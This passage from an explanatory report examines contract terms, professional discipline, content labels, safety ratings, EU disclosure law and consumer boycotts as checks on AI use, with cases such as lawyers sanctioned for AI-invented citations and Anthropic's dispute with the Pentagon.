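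This argument is weaker where the law is unsettled. Congress has passed no general law on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the executive branch often decides in secret what existing law allows. "All lawful uses" can therefore mean whatever government lawyers approve until a court disagrees. The argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to stop other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

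Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer can refuse to sell its product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely. PACCAR set a similar condition on Aurora's driverless trucks. Declining a sale doesn't reduce the government's power, since the government can build its own system or buy from another company. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered an orderly handover.

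The comparison with trucks works well for the weapons limit but not for the surveillance limit, because that limit concerns what a government should do even if the software works perfectly. The offer to leave is also less simple once staff depend on a model. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, and a supplier that changed its terms during a war could do real damage in that time. Anthropic had not changed its terms, since both limits had been in the contract from the start.

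Lin treated the government's response to Anthropic's public statements as retaliation, but the refusal to sign may have less constitutional protection. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) calls the refusal "a principled, even noble, stance" but argues that it is not itself speech, except perhaps if the government were forcing Anthropic to create expression to order. The majority in Washington took a similar view. Suppliers who want to keep their usage policies would therefore be safer relying on procurement law than on the First Amendment, though the September ruling has weakened the limits in procurement law too.

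The two sides' best arguments are partly compatible. The Pentagon may refuse to buy a restricted product, and Anthropic may refuse to sell an unrestricted one, so they could have stopped doing business with each other. But the Pentagon says that ending its own contracts would not have kept Claude out of its contractors' work. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already appeared to include ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

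### Usage policies and purchasing power as limits

A developer's usage policy can cover all of its customers, far more people than most union contracts cover. How well the developer can enforce it depends on where the model runs. When a business uses Claude through Anthropic's own service, the company can detect some misuse and close the account. On a classified military network, Anthropic has to trust the customer. It could sue over a breach, but it would first have to find out about one, and the evidence would probably be secret.

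A supplier's refusal does less for public safety if a rival accepts the job, because it then mostly changes whose model is used. It can still matter if the refusing company has the best model or if its reasons persuade others. The Pentagon had replacements ready, so Anthropic's limits probably prevented few of the uses it feared. But they made the terms of military AI contracts a public issue, and the surveillance term OpenAI added suggests that the attention had some effect.

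The Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove safeguards, while the hospital and city buyers described earlier used theirs to add them. A buyer's power over a supplier depends on how much the supplier needs the sale. Anthropic could refuse because most of its customers were outside the military, but a start-up that sold mainly to the military would probably have signed. Suppliers also did better when they objected together, as they did to the similar term in the General Services Administration's draft clause.

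Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. A company could then give up a safety term in private without Congress or the public knowing it had asked for one.

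## Professional bodies and the personal responsibility of their members

A developer like Anthropic has little control over what customers do with its model's answers. Professional bodies regulate many of the people who rely on those answers, such as lawyers and doctors.

### From licence to discipline

Licensing laws forbid people to do certain work without permission. In the United States, a state's supreme court usually decides who may practise law, often with help from a state bar. A medical board that the legislature set up decides who may practise medicine. The licence comes with duties such as competence, honesty and confidentiality.

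Anyone who thinks a member has broken a duty can complain to the licensing body, whose staff investigate. In serious cases, they bring charges before a panel, which hears evidence and imposes a penalty or recommends one to the court. Penalties range from a private warning to permanent loss of the licence. Licensing bodies rarely inspect members' work on their own initiative.

The rule that members are responsible for work done with AI, as they are for their own, extends an older one. A lawyer has always been responsible for a junior's draft, and is now responsible for a draft written by software in the same way. Regulators don't have to rewrite the rule whenever the technology changes, or prove which tool caused an error.

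The cost of a breach depends on the body that wrote the rule.

| Body | Source of its power | Its position on AI | The most a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State supreme courts and bars | State law | Ordinary conduct rules, which are binding | Licence to practise law |
| American Bar Association (ABA) | Voluntary membership | Advice on how the conduct rules apply | Nothing directly |
| State medical boards | State law | Ordinary standards of care, which are binding | Licence to practise medicine |
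| American Medical Association | Voluntary membership | Published principles | Membership |
| Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals | Contracts with hospitals, and recognition by Medicare | Voluntary guidance | Nothing so far |
| Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) | Royal charter and members' agreement | Binding standard since 9 March 2026 | Membership and the title "chartered surveyor" |
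| British accountancy institutes | Royal charters, plus state recognition for audit | Guidance on top of a binding ethics code | Membership and the right to sign audits |

Most professional bodies that can end a member's career rely on licensing laws. Anyone in Britain can survey a building without joining the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), but many mortgage lenders accept valuations only from its registered valuers, so expulsion could still end a valuer's career.

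### Lawyers' duties

The American Bar Association issued its first formal advice on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tool can and can't do, though they don't have to be experts. Before entering a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, they need the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the time they spend, not for the hours the software saved. Managers must set clear policies on AI use at their firms.

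The opinion is vaguer about how much a lawyer must verify, which "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". That is sensible, since a lawyer brainstorming questions for a witness needs to check less than one citing precedents, but the opinion sets no minimum.

In *Noland*, a 2025 case, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 and ruled that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't personally read and verified. California lawyers must also report sanctions above $1,000 to the State Bar, so the bar doesn't have to wait for a complaint, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. In April 2026 the bar charged two lawyers over AI-generated citations and settled with a third, according to the Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026). The third lawyer accepted conditions that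 included a short suspension, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026).

Regulators disagree about whether AI needs separate rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. According to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, California is considering changes to its conduct rules and Florida has already made some. The article argues that lawyers' existing duty to supervise already covers AI and that the new rules will become outdated. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring every lawyer to certify how they had used AI, but decided against it. Certification might remind careless lawyers to check their work, but those willing to sign a brief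 without reading it could treat the certificate the same way.

### From a false citation to a suspension

Mike Singh Sethi, an immigration lawyer in Orange County, California, signed a brief for three people seeking asylum. A law graduate without a licence had drafted the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer at the firm had read the cited cases. Two of the cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", didn't exist. Two others were real but didn't contain the words the brief quoted. The government's lawyers didn't mention any of this in their answer.

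Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two false citations while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called typographical errors, and offered two real cases with similar names that did not support his points. At the hearing in October 2025, the judges asked Rounds three times whether AI had produced the errors. He denied it each time, then conceded a few minutes later that it was "possible". (The clients won their appeal anyway.)

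The judges had found more invented cases in two other briefs that Sethi had signed, and ordered both lawyers to explain themselves. The two replied that their firm banned AI, that its drafters had probably used it anyway, and that they had hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief.

In a disciplinary order of 3 June, *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients and opponents in every pending case. For two years, every filing from their firm must state under penalty of perjury whether anyone used AI and confirm that the signer has reviewed it. The court also sent the order to the State Bar, which can act against the lawyers' licences.

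In the judges' view, a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, wherever it came from, so the firm's ban on AI was no defence. They stressed that they were not punishing the use of AI. They wrote that the penalty was severe because of the repeated dishonesty, and that a prompt admission might have earned a lighter one.

Twelve days after the order, government disciplinary lawyers asked the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that hears appeals from immigration courts, to suspend Sethi too. The Board's regulations require it to immediately suspend any lawyer whom a federal court has suspended. Its *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026) confirmed a suspension from every immigration court in the country for the same six months. For an immigration lawyer, this must have been a far heavier penalty than the fine.

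### 2,334 cases and the range of penalties

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). These include cases that ended in a warning rather than a penalty, and cases involving people who represented themselves. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Where a lawyer had to pay money, the median was $3,000. The largest sum was about $110,000, in an Oregon case, though such figures can include the other side's legal fees.

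In one of the milder cases, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a training course and set up checking procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). A federal appeals court reprimanded a Pennsylvania lawyer who had not read or verified the cases he cited (Bloomberg Law, *Court Cites Lack of Competent Representation in AI Misuse Case*, 2026).

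Other courts have been harsher. In a Mississippi dispute in which both sides filed invented citations, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from practising before it for six months over filings in a murder case (ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*). Nebraska's highest court threw out an appeal because its brief was full of fabricated authority. This hurt the client too, and the lawyer later lost his licence temporarily (Vaquill's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026)). In Britain a tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino's *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (2026)).

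Dishonesty or other misconduct contributed to many of the longest suspensions. An Ontario tribunal suspended a Toronto lawyer for six months and ordered her to pay $10,000, partly because she had lied to a court about using ChatGPT. *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied* (Mach, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warned against treating six months as the standard penalty for misusing AI. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases and, when told to produce them, filed 1,395 pages of other cases. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments.

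### Have penalties reduced the problem?

Penalties did not stop the early growth. A New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first case to make news worldwide. American entries involving lawyers then rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. Many more lawyers were using AI by then, so errors per AI-assisted filing may have fallen even as the total rose.

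The number of cases Charlotin has logged worldwide has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, though that figure will probably rise as he finds more decisions. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, rather than punishment.

The American figures in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), a Maryland bar article, allow a rough test of Charlotin's explanation. People representing themselves have no licence to lose, so if fear of discipline were the main cause of improvement, lawyers should account for a shrinking share of cases. Their share hardly moved, from about 40% in 2025 to 38% in the first seven months of 2026. This fits Charlotin's account, but the evidence is weak because lawyers may have taken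 up AI faster than other people over the same period.

Langham's figures suggest that courts have become less severe, although she describes an "ongoing crackdown". Courts imposed monetary sanctions in about 19% of American cases in 2025 and 9% in the first seven months of 2026. They made 59 disciplinary referrals in 208 cases involving lawyers in 2025, and 21 in 256 such cases in 2026. Some of the later cases may still lead to penalties. Judges may also be reserving penalties for lawyers who lie, as the Ninth Circuit's reasoning implies.

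Clio, which sells software to law firms, puts the recorded cases at about one in 41,000 American court cases in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, but acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher because some errors go unnoticed. The errors may also be getting harder to see. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law, according to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026). A clerk can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to learn that a brief misdescribes it. So the database could show fewer invented cases while the number of undetected errors stays the same.

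### Doctors and hospitals

State medical boards treat AI much as courts do. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which coordinates them but can't discipline anyone, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A doctor who follows or rejects a recommendation should be able to explain why. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' association, has argued that the developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability when the system fails. The association has an interest in shifting liability away from its members, but doctors can't inspect the software and often didn't choose it, so its point is reasonable.

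There is no well-known case of an American medical board suspending a doctor for trusting AI. One reason may be that medical errors are harder to prove than invented citations in a legal brief. If a doctor misses sepsis after software ranked the patient as low-risk, the board has to decide whether a competent doctor would have caught it without the software. Medical records are also private, whereas briefs are public and opposing lawyers look for errors in them.

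The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 20,000 American health-care organisations, can influence hospitals as well as doctors. In September 2025 it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to decide who is responsible for AI, protect patients' data and, where appropriate, tell patients when AI is involved in their care. It also advises them to check that a tool works on their own patients, monitor it afterwards, train staff and report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. In the 2023 hospital survey described earlier, many hospitals weren't testing their models.

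The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital that ignores it keeps its accreditation. The two organisations promised more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate. The guidance would matter much more if the Commission made it part of its accreditation standards. Hospitals must meet federal conditions to receive money from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and accreditation by the Commission counts as proof that they do. A hospital that lost its accreditation could ask state inspectors to assess it instead, but few hospitals would want to risk a gap in payments.

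Even mandatory standards might achieve less than hoped. Miranda Lam and colleagues compared about 4,400 American hospitals in the *BMJ* in 2018. Of the Medicare patients treated for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that state inspectors had reviewed, a difference the researchers did not consider statistically significant. The study was not about AI, but it suggests that inspecting a hospital's procedures does not ensure better care. A nurse whose union contract protects her right to overrule AI software might do more for a particular patient than such standards would.

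### Surveyors, architects and accountants

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone further than most professional bodies in regulating its members' use of AI. *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers* (McArdle and Benz, 2025) describes its AI standard as the first binding global one from a professional body. Since 9 March 2026, firms have had to adopt policies on AI, keep a register of its risks and record the checks they made before choosing a tool. They must also tell clients when they use AI, and the surveyor remains personally accountable for the output.

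These duties make a breach easier to prove. Experts can disagree about whether a careful surveyor would have noticed a wrong valuation, but not about whether the firm kept a risk register. However, firms may keep perfect registers and still not look closely at the valuations. RICS can fine or expel members, but no prominent penalty under the standard has appeared in its first nine months.

Other British professions rely mostly on advice. The Royal Institute of British Architects found that 59% of practices used AI, but it only recommends policies. In late 2025 neither the Institution of Civil Engineers nor the Institution of Structural Engineers had a formal AI standard, even though an engineer's mistake can make a building collapse. Their members must still work competently, so they may not rely on a bad calculation from an AI tool.

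The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, published guidance in March 2026 on generative AI and AI agents in audits. The regulator expects audit firms to check and document what the tools produce, according to *AI accountability in professional services* (McArdle and Benz, 2026). The guidance adds no new rules, but the auditing standards behind it are binding, and the regulator can fine a firm that signs off accounts without enough evidence. McArdle and Benz, who write for insurers, think documented AI use may be easier to insure. That gives firms a second reason to keep records, unless their professional liability insurer excludes AI altogether.

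Audit rules don't cover everything that accountancy firms publish. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a report on AI by KPMG, one of the four largest accountancy firms, was itself full of AI hallucinations. Such reports are not audits, and the main consequence of errors in them is probably embarrassment.

### How well people catch AI's errors

A duty to check AI output helps the public only if the people checking find the errors, and experts often miss them. In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. They rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct 45% of the time and the least experienced 20%.

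The same happened with other kinds of diagnosis. In *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Explanations of the model's reasoning did not reliably protect them from its mistakes, which is a problem for rules that rely on explanations to help professionals judge a tool.

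The evidence is mixed on whether people check AI output less well when they are hurried. Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In law, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn suggests that overworked lawyers with little support are tempted to rely on AI. But small firms dominate the American profession, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence that they are at higher risk than it seems.

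Better AI may also make people check less carefully. In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help of differing quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Similarly, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images missed 16% of targets when one image in ten contained a target, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

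If checkers of AI output behaved the same way, they would miss 16 errors per thousand answers from a tool that was wrong 10% of the time, but only 3 from a tool that was wrong 1% of the time. The better tool would still be safer, even though checkers would catch a smaller proportion of its mistakes. These percentages come from a very different task, but they suggest why better AI could reduce errors more than better discipline, as Charlotin believes has happened in the courts.

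Expert review in scientific publishing also misses many mistakes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

Software can do part of the checking. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers free tools that compare citations with court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A court could run these tools on every filing to catch invented cases before a judge read them. A person would still have to check for misread cases. In tests from 2024, two leading legal research tools gave false or poorly supported answers 17% and 33% of the time. The Ninth Circuit thinks such errors may harm the profession more than invented cases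 in the long run.

### People with no licence to lose

Software and AI engineers mostly need no licence. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, has an ethics code and can expel members who break it, but employers don't require membership. An engineer who helps release a faulty triage tool therefore risks losing a job at most, whereas a doctor who relies on the tool could lose their career. Licensing AI engineers would also be difficult at present, because an exam needs agreed standards of good practice and experts still disagree about which safeguards work.

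People can also use AI without hiring a professional. Those representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's October count. In Britain, they account for 64% of the 100 entries in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), compared with 18% for lawyers, though some entries are only suspected cases. Courts can fine people who represent themselves or reject their papers, but no bar can discipline them. Pfefferkorn points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so many are choosing between AI and no help at all.

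State bars can try to stop companies from practising law without a licence, and medical boards have similar powers over medicine. But it is hard to say when a chatbot's general information becomes legal or medical advice. Consumer protection law has sometimes been easier to use. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service matched a human lawyer's work, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Stricter duties on professionals could push more clients towards chatbots if the cost of careful checking raised professionals' fees.

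In May 2026 the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) surveyed 419 of its members, and 60% thought that government intervention on AI regulation should increase, while 15% disagreed, according to its *Chartered Accountants call for urgent government AI regulation* (2026). In a separate study for the institute, 72% of accounting professionals worried that generative AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. ICAS can already expel its members, but it has no authority over AI developers. Many of the members surveyed may have been thinking of developers, so the results don't show that they think the institute's discipline has failed.

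## Labels, ratings and boycotts

People who ask a chatbot for advice instead of a lawyer or doctor have no licensing body to complain to, so they have to judge the product themselves. Labels can show that someone used AI to make a text, image or song, and certificates can show that a work is human-made. Ratings can grade the safety of an AI product or of the company that sells it.

### Labels on AI-made content

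The main technical system for labelling is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A camera or image generator that supports the standard attaches a record of how it made the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key. The signature covers a digital fingerprint of the file, so software can detect later changes to the image or the record. A social media platform can read the record and show users a notice.

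A valid credential proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the picture shows something true, and it is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without the credential. Companies need a certificate to sign files, and the issuer can revoke it. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer made the camera sign an image it hadn't taken.

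Steam, the largest online store for PC games, relies on developers to disclose their use of AI. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has required them to state on a game's page whether it contains AI-made material. Valve reviews games before release and can remove those that break its rules, but it can't easily tell how a studio made its art. Activision added a disclosure to *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* in February 2025, months after release, and after players had complained about a zombie Santa with six fingers. In January 2026 Valve clarified that the requirement doesn't cover tools that only make developers more efficient, so a studio can use AI to help write code without disclosing it.

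Deezer, a French music streaming service, uses its own software rather than uploaders' disclosures to find fully AI-made songs, then tags their albums and keeps the songs out of recommendations. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks and tagged over 14 million albums, according to a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer also promised to add a switch by the end of the year that hides such music from searches. Because Deezer both issues the label and checks it, a musician whose song it tags by mistake has to complain to Deezer.

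Listeners need help identifying AI-made music. In a 2025 survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't tell fully AI-made songs from human ones. A year later, Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-made music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% had some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% would be wrong about their playlists.

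Deezer's AI tags haven't deterred uploaders. AI-made songs rose from 39% of daily uploads in January 2026 to 44% in April (Music In Africa, *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*) and to over half by July (Paste, *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*). They made up only 1 to 3% of streams in April. Deezer judged about 85% of those streams fraudulent and refused to pay for them, which probably hurts uploaders more than a tag does.

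### Certificates for human work

The Authors Guild, the largest American association of writers, launched its "Human Authored" certificate in January 2025. An author registers a book, signs a licence agreement and receives a logo to print on the book. Readers can look up the title in a public database. The rules allow small uses of AI, such as checking spelling.

The Guild takes the author's word for it. If an author lies, the Guild can withdraw the certificate and sue, because it owns the logo as a trademark, but someone has to discover the lie first. Software that claims to detect AI-written text is a poor way to find out. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector as 98% accurate when tests found it was 53% accurate.

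Someone who makes a false declaration can still lose a lot if the truth comes out. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including game of the year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Its studio had declared that it used no generative AI and then confirmed using some during production. An unknown author has less to lose, and the temptation to lie will grow if readers start paying more for human work.

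Certificates of human authorship protect writers' incomes and readers' preferences. They do almost nothing for safety, since a person can write a dangerous medical guide without AI.

### Ratings of products and companies

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents on films and apps, tests AI products by using them as a child might. In 2025 it rated Meta AI and the companion app Character.AI "unacceptable" for young users. It rated the children's and teenagers' versions of Google's Gemini "high risk", partly because they seemed to be the adult product with some filters added. It rated ChatGPT "moderate". Common Sense Media has partnered with OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, since 2024, which is a reason to seek a second opinion on that rating but doesn't prove it wrong.

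The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, grades companies instead of products. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven AI and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Each company's final grade is the average of the experts' grades, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

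Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's grades with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest grades were for "existential safety", roughly a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. No company scored above D+ in that category, according to the institute's two-page summary. The top overall grade has barely changed, from a C in the first edition in 2024 to a C+ in December 2025, though comparisons between editions are rough because the institute changes the indicators.

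The grades are also easy to misread. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs. Much of the Index covers governance and openness, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy without changing its chatbot. Those documents may prevent harm later, but a parent choosing a chatbot learns more from Common Sense Media's tests.

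No public body supervises either rater. A company that thinks its grade is unfair can publish a rebuttal or refuse to answer the next survey. It could sue over a false statement of fact, but a grade is mostly an opinion, which American law protects strongly.

### How often platforms attach the labels they promise

In autumn 2025, staff at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools.

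A second test in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since the first test.

Some failures had a simple technical cause. Meta's image generator marked its pictures as AI-made in a format from the IPTC, the news industry's standards body, while OpenAI and Google used Content Credentials. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* found that Instagram recognised some of Meta's images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, apparently because they weren't reading the IPTC field. All eight platforms in a Washington Post report, carried by the AI Incident Database, removed the marker from an AI-made video.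 Only YouTube added a warning, which it hid in the clip's description.

These tests probably overstate the platforms' performance, because they used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output. A fraudster can choose software that adds no marker.

### Why partial labelling misleads

If 500 of 1,000 posts are made with AI and a platform labels 40% of those 500, it labels 200 posts and leaves 800 unlabelled, 300 of them AI-made. A reader who assumes every unlabelled post is human work will be wrong 37.5% of the time.

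If *s* is the share of posts made with AI and *r* is the share of those that the platform labels, the share of unlabelled posts made with AI is *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *sr*). The table uses the same 1,000 posts and some of the rates from Indicator's second test.

| Share of AI posts labelled | Unlabelled posts | AI-made posts among them | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (Instagram) | 929 | 429 | 46% |
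| 40% | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |
| 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) | 665 | 165 | 25% |
| 90% | 550 | 50 | 9% |

An unlabelled post is somewhat less likely to be AI-made than a post picked at random, so partial labelling gives a careful reader some information. But that information becomes less useful as AI content spreads. If 800 of the 1,000 posts were AI-made and the platform still labelled 40% of the AI-made ones, 71% of the unlabelled posts would be AI-made.

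Readers may well draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. A 2020 paper by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this with warnings about false news. In one experiment with 1,568 Americans, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without one. The numbers may differ for AI labels, which make no claim about truth, but the mistake is similar.

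### What labels do to belief, trust and sales

An AI label makes people a little more sceptical. In a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the headlines and willingness to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of the label "false". People reacted this way largely because they assumed that AI had written the headlines without human help.

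Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon had 1,483 Americans read news articles, some of which had an AI label. Readers trusted the publisher less when an article had the label, but they didn't judge the articles to be less accurate or fair. Listing the sources behind the article removed most of the loss of trust.

Labelling political messages as AI-written can inform voters without making the messages less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The message moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, even though about 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

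The effect on sales can be much larger. In an experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as experienced staff. When the company disclosed at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. People may now be more used to talking to machines, but the result still explains why honest sellers may regret volunteering a label, and why some governments have made disclosure compulsory.

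### The EU's legal duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes several kinds of disclosure a legal requirement. The table lists these duties and the extra time for older systems, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Developer | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-made audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect | Developer | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
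| Inform people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The duty to label text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers that use AI carefully can therefore avoid the label. Union contracts require some American publishers, such as Ziff Davis, to use one anyway.

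The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* accompanies the law. It has a section for developers on marking and detection, and one for deployers on visible labels. The code came out on 10 June 2026, and the Commission has since judged it adequate, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Companies that follow the code can more easily show that they comply with Article 50. A company that ignores it must still obey Article 50, and national authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it doesn't.

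The duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and it doesn't require social media platforms to read the marks that developers add. The platforms in Indicator's tests could keep ignoring those marks without breaking Article 50, though the EU's separate law on large platforms puts some pressure on them. California addresses this more directly by requiring large platforms to show provenance data from January 2027.

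A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance either. Since August 2026, California's law has also required large AI companies to offer a free tool for detecting content made by their own systems. That month, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of the providers it examined seemed to have no such tool. Only one of the other providers' tools recognised every image from its own company's generator. The last part of Article 50 took effect only in December, so it is too early to tell whether European fines will produce better results.

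### The campaign against ChatGPT

Consumers can also punish a company by dropping its products. The largest test so far came in early 2026, when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms hours after the government had banned Anthropic for refusing them. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

On the Saturday after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often than the day before, while downloads fell by 13%, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at roughly three times their average, according to *State of AI 2026*, an analysis from the market research company Sensor Tower (Huang, 2026). These figures don't show how many people left, because nobody published the normal number of uninstalls.

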